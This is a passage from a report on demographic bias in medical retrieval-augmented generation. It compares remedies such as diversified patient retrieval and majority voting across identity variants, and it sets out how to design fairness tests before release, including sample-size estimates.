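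This method does not transfer well to medicine. Kim and colleagues wanted a balanced set of answers across many questions, but each patient needs documents that fit their own illness. A retriever that favored papers about women would also return more of those papers to men.

*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* calls for medical retrievers that give nearly the same embedding to two questions that differ only in an irrelevant identity cue. Training a retriever to do this could make its searches less accurate, because the retrievers that Chen and colleagues studied handle gender and relevance together. The training data would also need examples in which identity matters, or the retriever might learn to ignore pregnancy and dark skin.

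Changing how the system reranks search results may not help. Oliveira and colleagues tried a reranking method that uses links between Wikipedia passages. Across 12,474 tests, the share of answers that changed with an identity term differed by only 0.08 percentage points between this method and ordinary search.

### Retrieving a more varied set of patients

Lunardi and colleagues also tried retrieving a more varied set of past patients from MIMIC-III. The system drew patients at random, with better matches more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the five best matches. A setting, α, controlled how strongly the draw favored good matches. An imbalance score of 0 again means that the retrieved patients have the same mix as the whole collection.

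| Method | Accuracy | Gender imbalance | Ethnic imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best matches | 92% | 0.324 | 0.172 |
| Random draw, α = 8 | about 88% | 0.287 | 0.171 |
| Random draw, α = 4 | about 88% | 0.199 | 0.167 |
| Random draw, α = 1 | about 79% | 0.175 | 0.166 |
| No retrieved patients | 80% | | |

At α = 4, gender imbalance fell by more than a third, but accuracy dropped by about four points, or roughly 50% more errors. At α = 1, retrieving patients was no more useful than retrieving none, so the patients were probably drawn almost at random. Even then, ethnic imbalance barely changed. Nearly all of it seems to have come from retrieving only five patients, which a more varied search cannot fix.

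The trade also did little for patients. The accuracy gap between women and men was only about one percentage point to begin with, and it was one or two points with five random draws. Lunardi and colleagues describe the gain as greater fairness, but most of it was a more balanced mix of retrieved patients. A hospital that made this trade would accept more errors for everyone to correct an imbalance that had almost no measurable effect on the answers. The trade might be worthwhile for a disease that looks different across groups, which this task did not test.

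### Comparing answers for several identities

After the model answers, a system can ask the same question with other identities and compare the results. Ji and colleagues tested one such method, a majority vote.

A majority vote across versions of a question can erase differences that should exist. Suppose a woman has abdominal pain, and the system runs her question three times, describing the patient as a woman, as a man and without a stated sex. If only the first version leads to a recommendation for a pregnancy test, the vote is two to one against it. The advice would then show no gap between groups, but it would dangerously omit a test the woman needs.

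A safer use is to send disagreements to a clinician. This could catch confident errors that a rule based on the model's confidence would miss. For example, GPT-5.1 made a confident mistake about HIV-related kidney disease when the case mentioned the patient's sexual orientation, but answered correctly when it did not.

The extra questions take computing time, and the system would raise false alarms because models sometimes change their answers even when the question is identical. Asking each version several times would reduce false alarms but multiply the computing time. The method also works better for stated cues than for implied ones, because it is easier for a system to replace "woman" with "man" than to retell a patient's story in another voice without changing the facts.

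### What to test before release

A sound test of a remedy needs two sets of cases. The first contains cases where clinicians have confirmed that the correct answer does not depend on identity, as two medical experts did for the 100 vignettes in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023). The second contains cases where identity should change the answer, such as when the patient may be pregnant. A remedy that makes answers more uniform should improve results on the first set without lowering accuracy on the second.

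Each case in the first set should have a version that doesn't mention identity, as in the test by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, and matched versions for each group. It should also have versions that only imply the patient's identity, preferably based on messages from people in those groups. Without the version that omits identity, the test would miss harm that affects every group equally.

The tester should run each version several times to measure how often the answers change by chance, and should add a neutral rewording of similar length as a control. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* included a similar control. A random change to the question altered 2% of answers from BioLinkBERT, an early medical model, while describing the patient as a homosexual woman altered 23%. The difference between these figures is much more informative than the 23% alone.

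For a RAG system, the same model should answer every case under three conditions: without documents, with documents found using the full message, and with documents found using an identity-free query. *Who Benefits from RAG?* and *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* compared a model with and without retrieval, but the third condition helps locate the cause:

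| Comparison of group gaps | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Full-message search minus no documents | The total effect of retrieval |
| Identity-free search minus no documents | The effect of giving every version the same documents |
| Full-message search minus identity-free search | The effect of identity on the search |

The tester should record the retrieved documents and the answer together for each case. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the earlier version of Oliveira and colleagues' study, concluded that the retriever was the main cause of changed answers because the retrieved documents and the answers varied most with the same kinds of identity term. The case-by-case counts in the later version don't support this conclusion for two of the three models.

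Recommendations of too little care and too much care should be counted separately. If a model tells ten women who need a doctor to stay home and sends ten other women to the hospital unnecessarily, its average level of care looks right, but its advice was wrong for all 20. Results should include each group's accuracy and its rates of too little and too much care, before and after any remedy. These figures would show whether a gap between groups shrank because one group's care got worse.

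The number of cases depends on the smallest gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy of size g with a paired test, the tester needs roughly

number of pairs = d × (2.8 ÷ g)²

where d is the share of pairs in which correctness changes. If d is 15%, detecting a five-point gap takes about 470 pairs, and detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,900. Measuring whether retrieval changes the gap by two points could take twice as many. These must be different cases, since 16 versions of one vignette provide much less information than 16 vignettes.

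A nonsignificant difference should not count as a pass, because a small test will often miss a large bias. The developer should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and release the system only if the whole confidence interval falls below that limit. The developer also needs to repeat the test whenever the model, retriever or document collection changes. In Kim and colleagues' tests on political questions, the retriever setting that balanced one language model's answers left another's biased.
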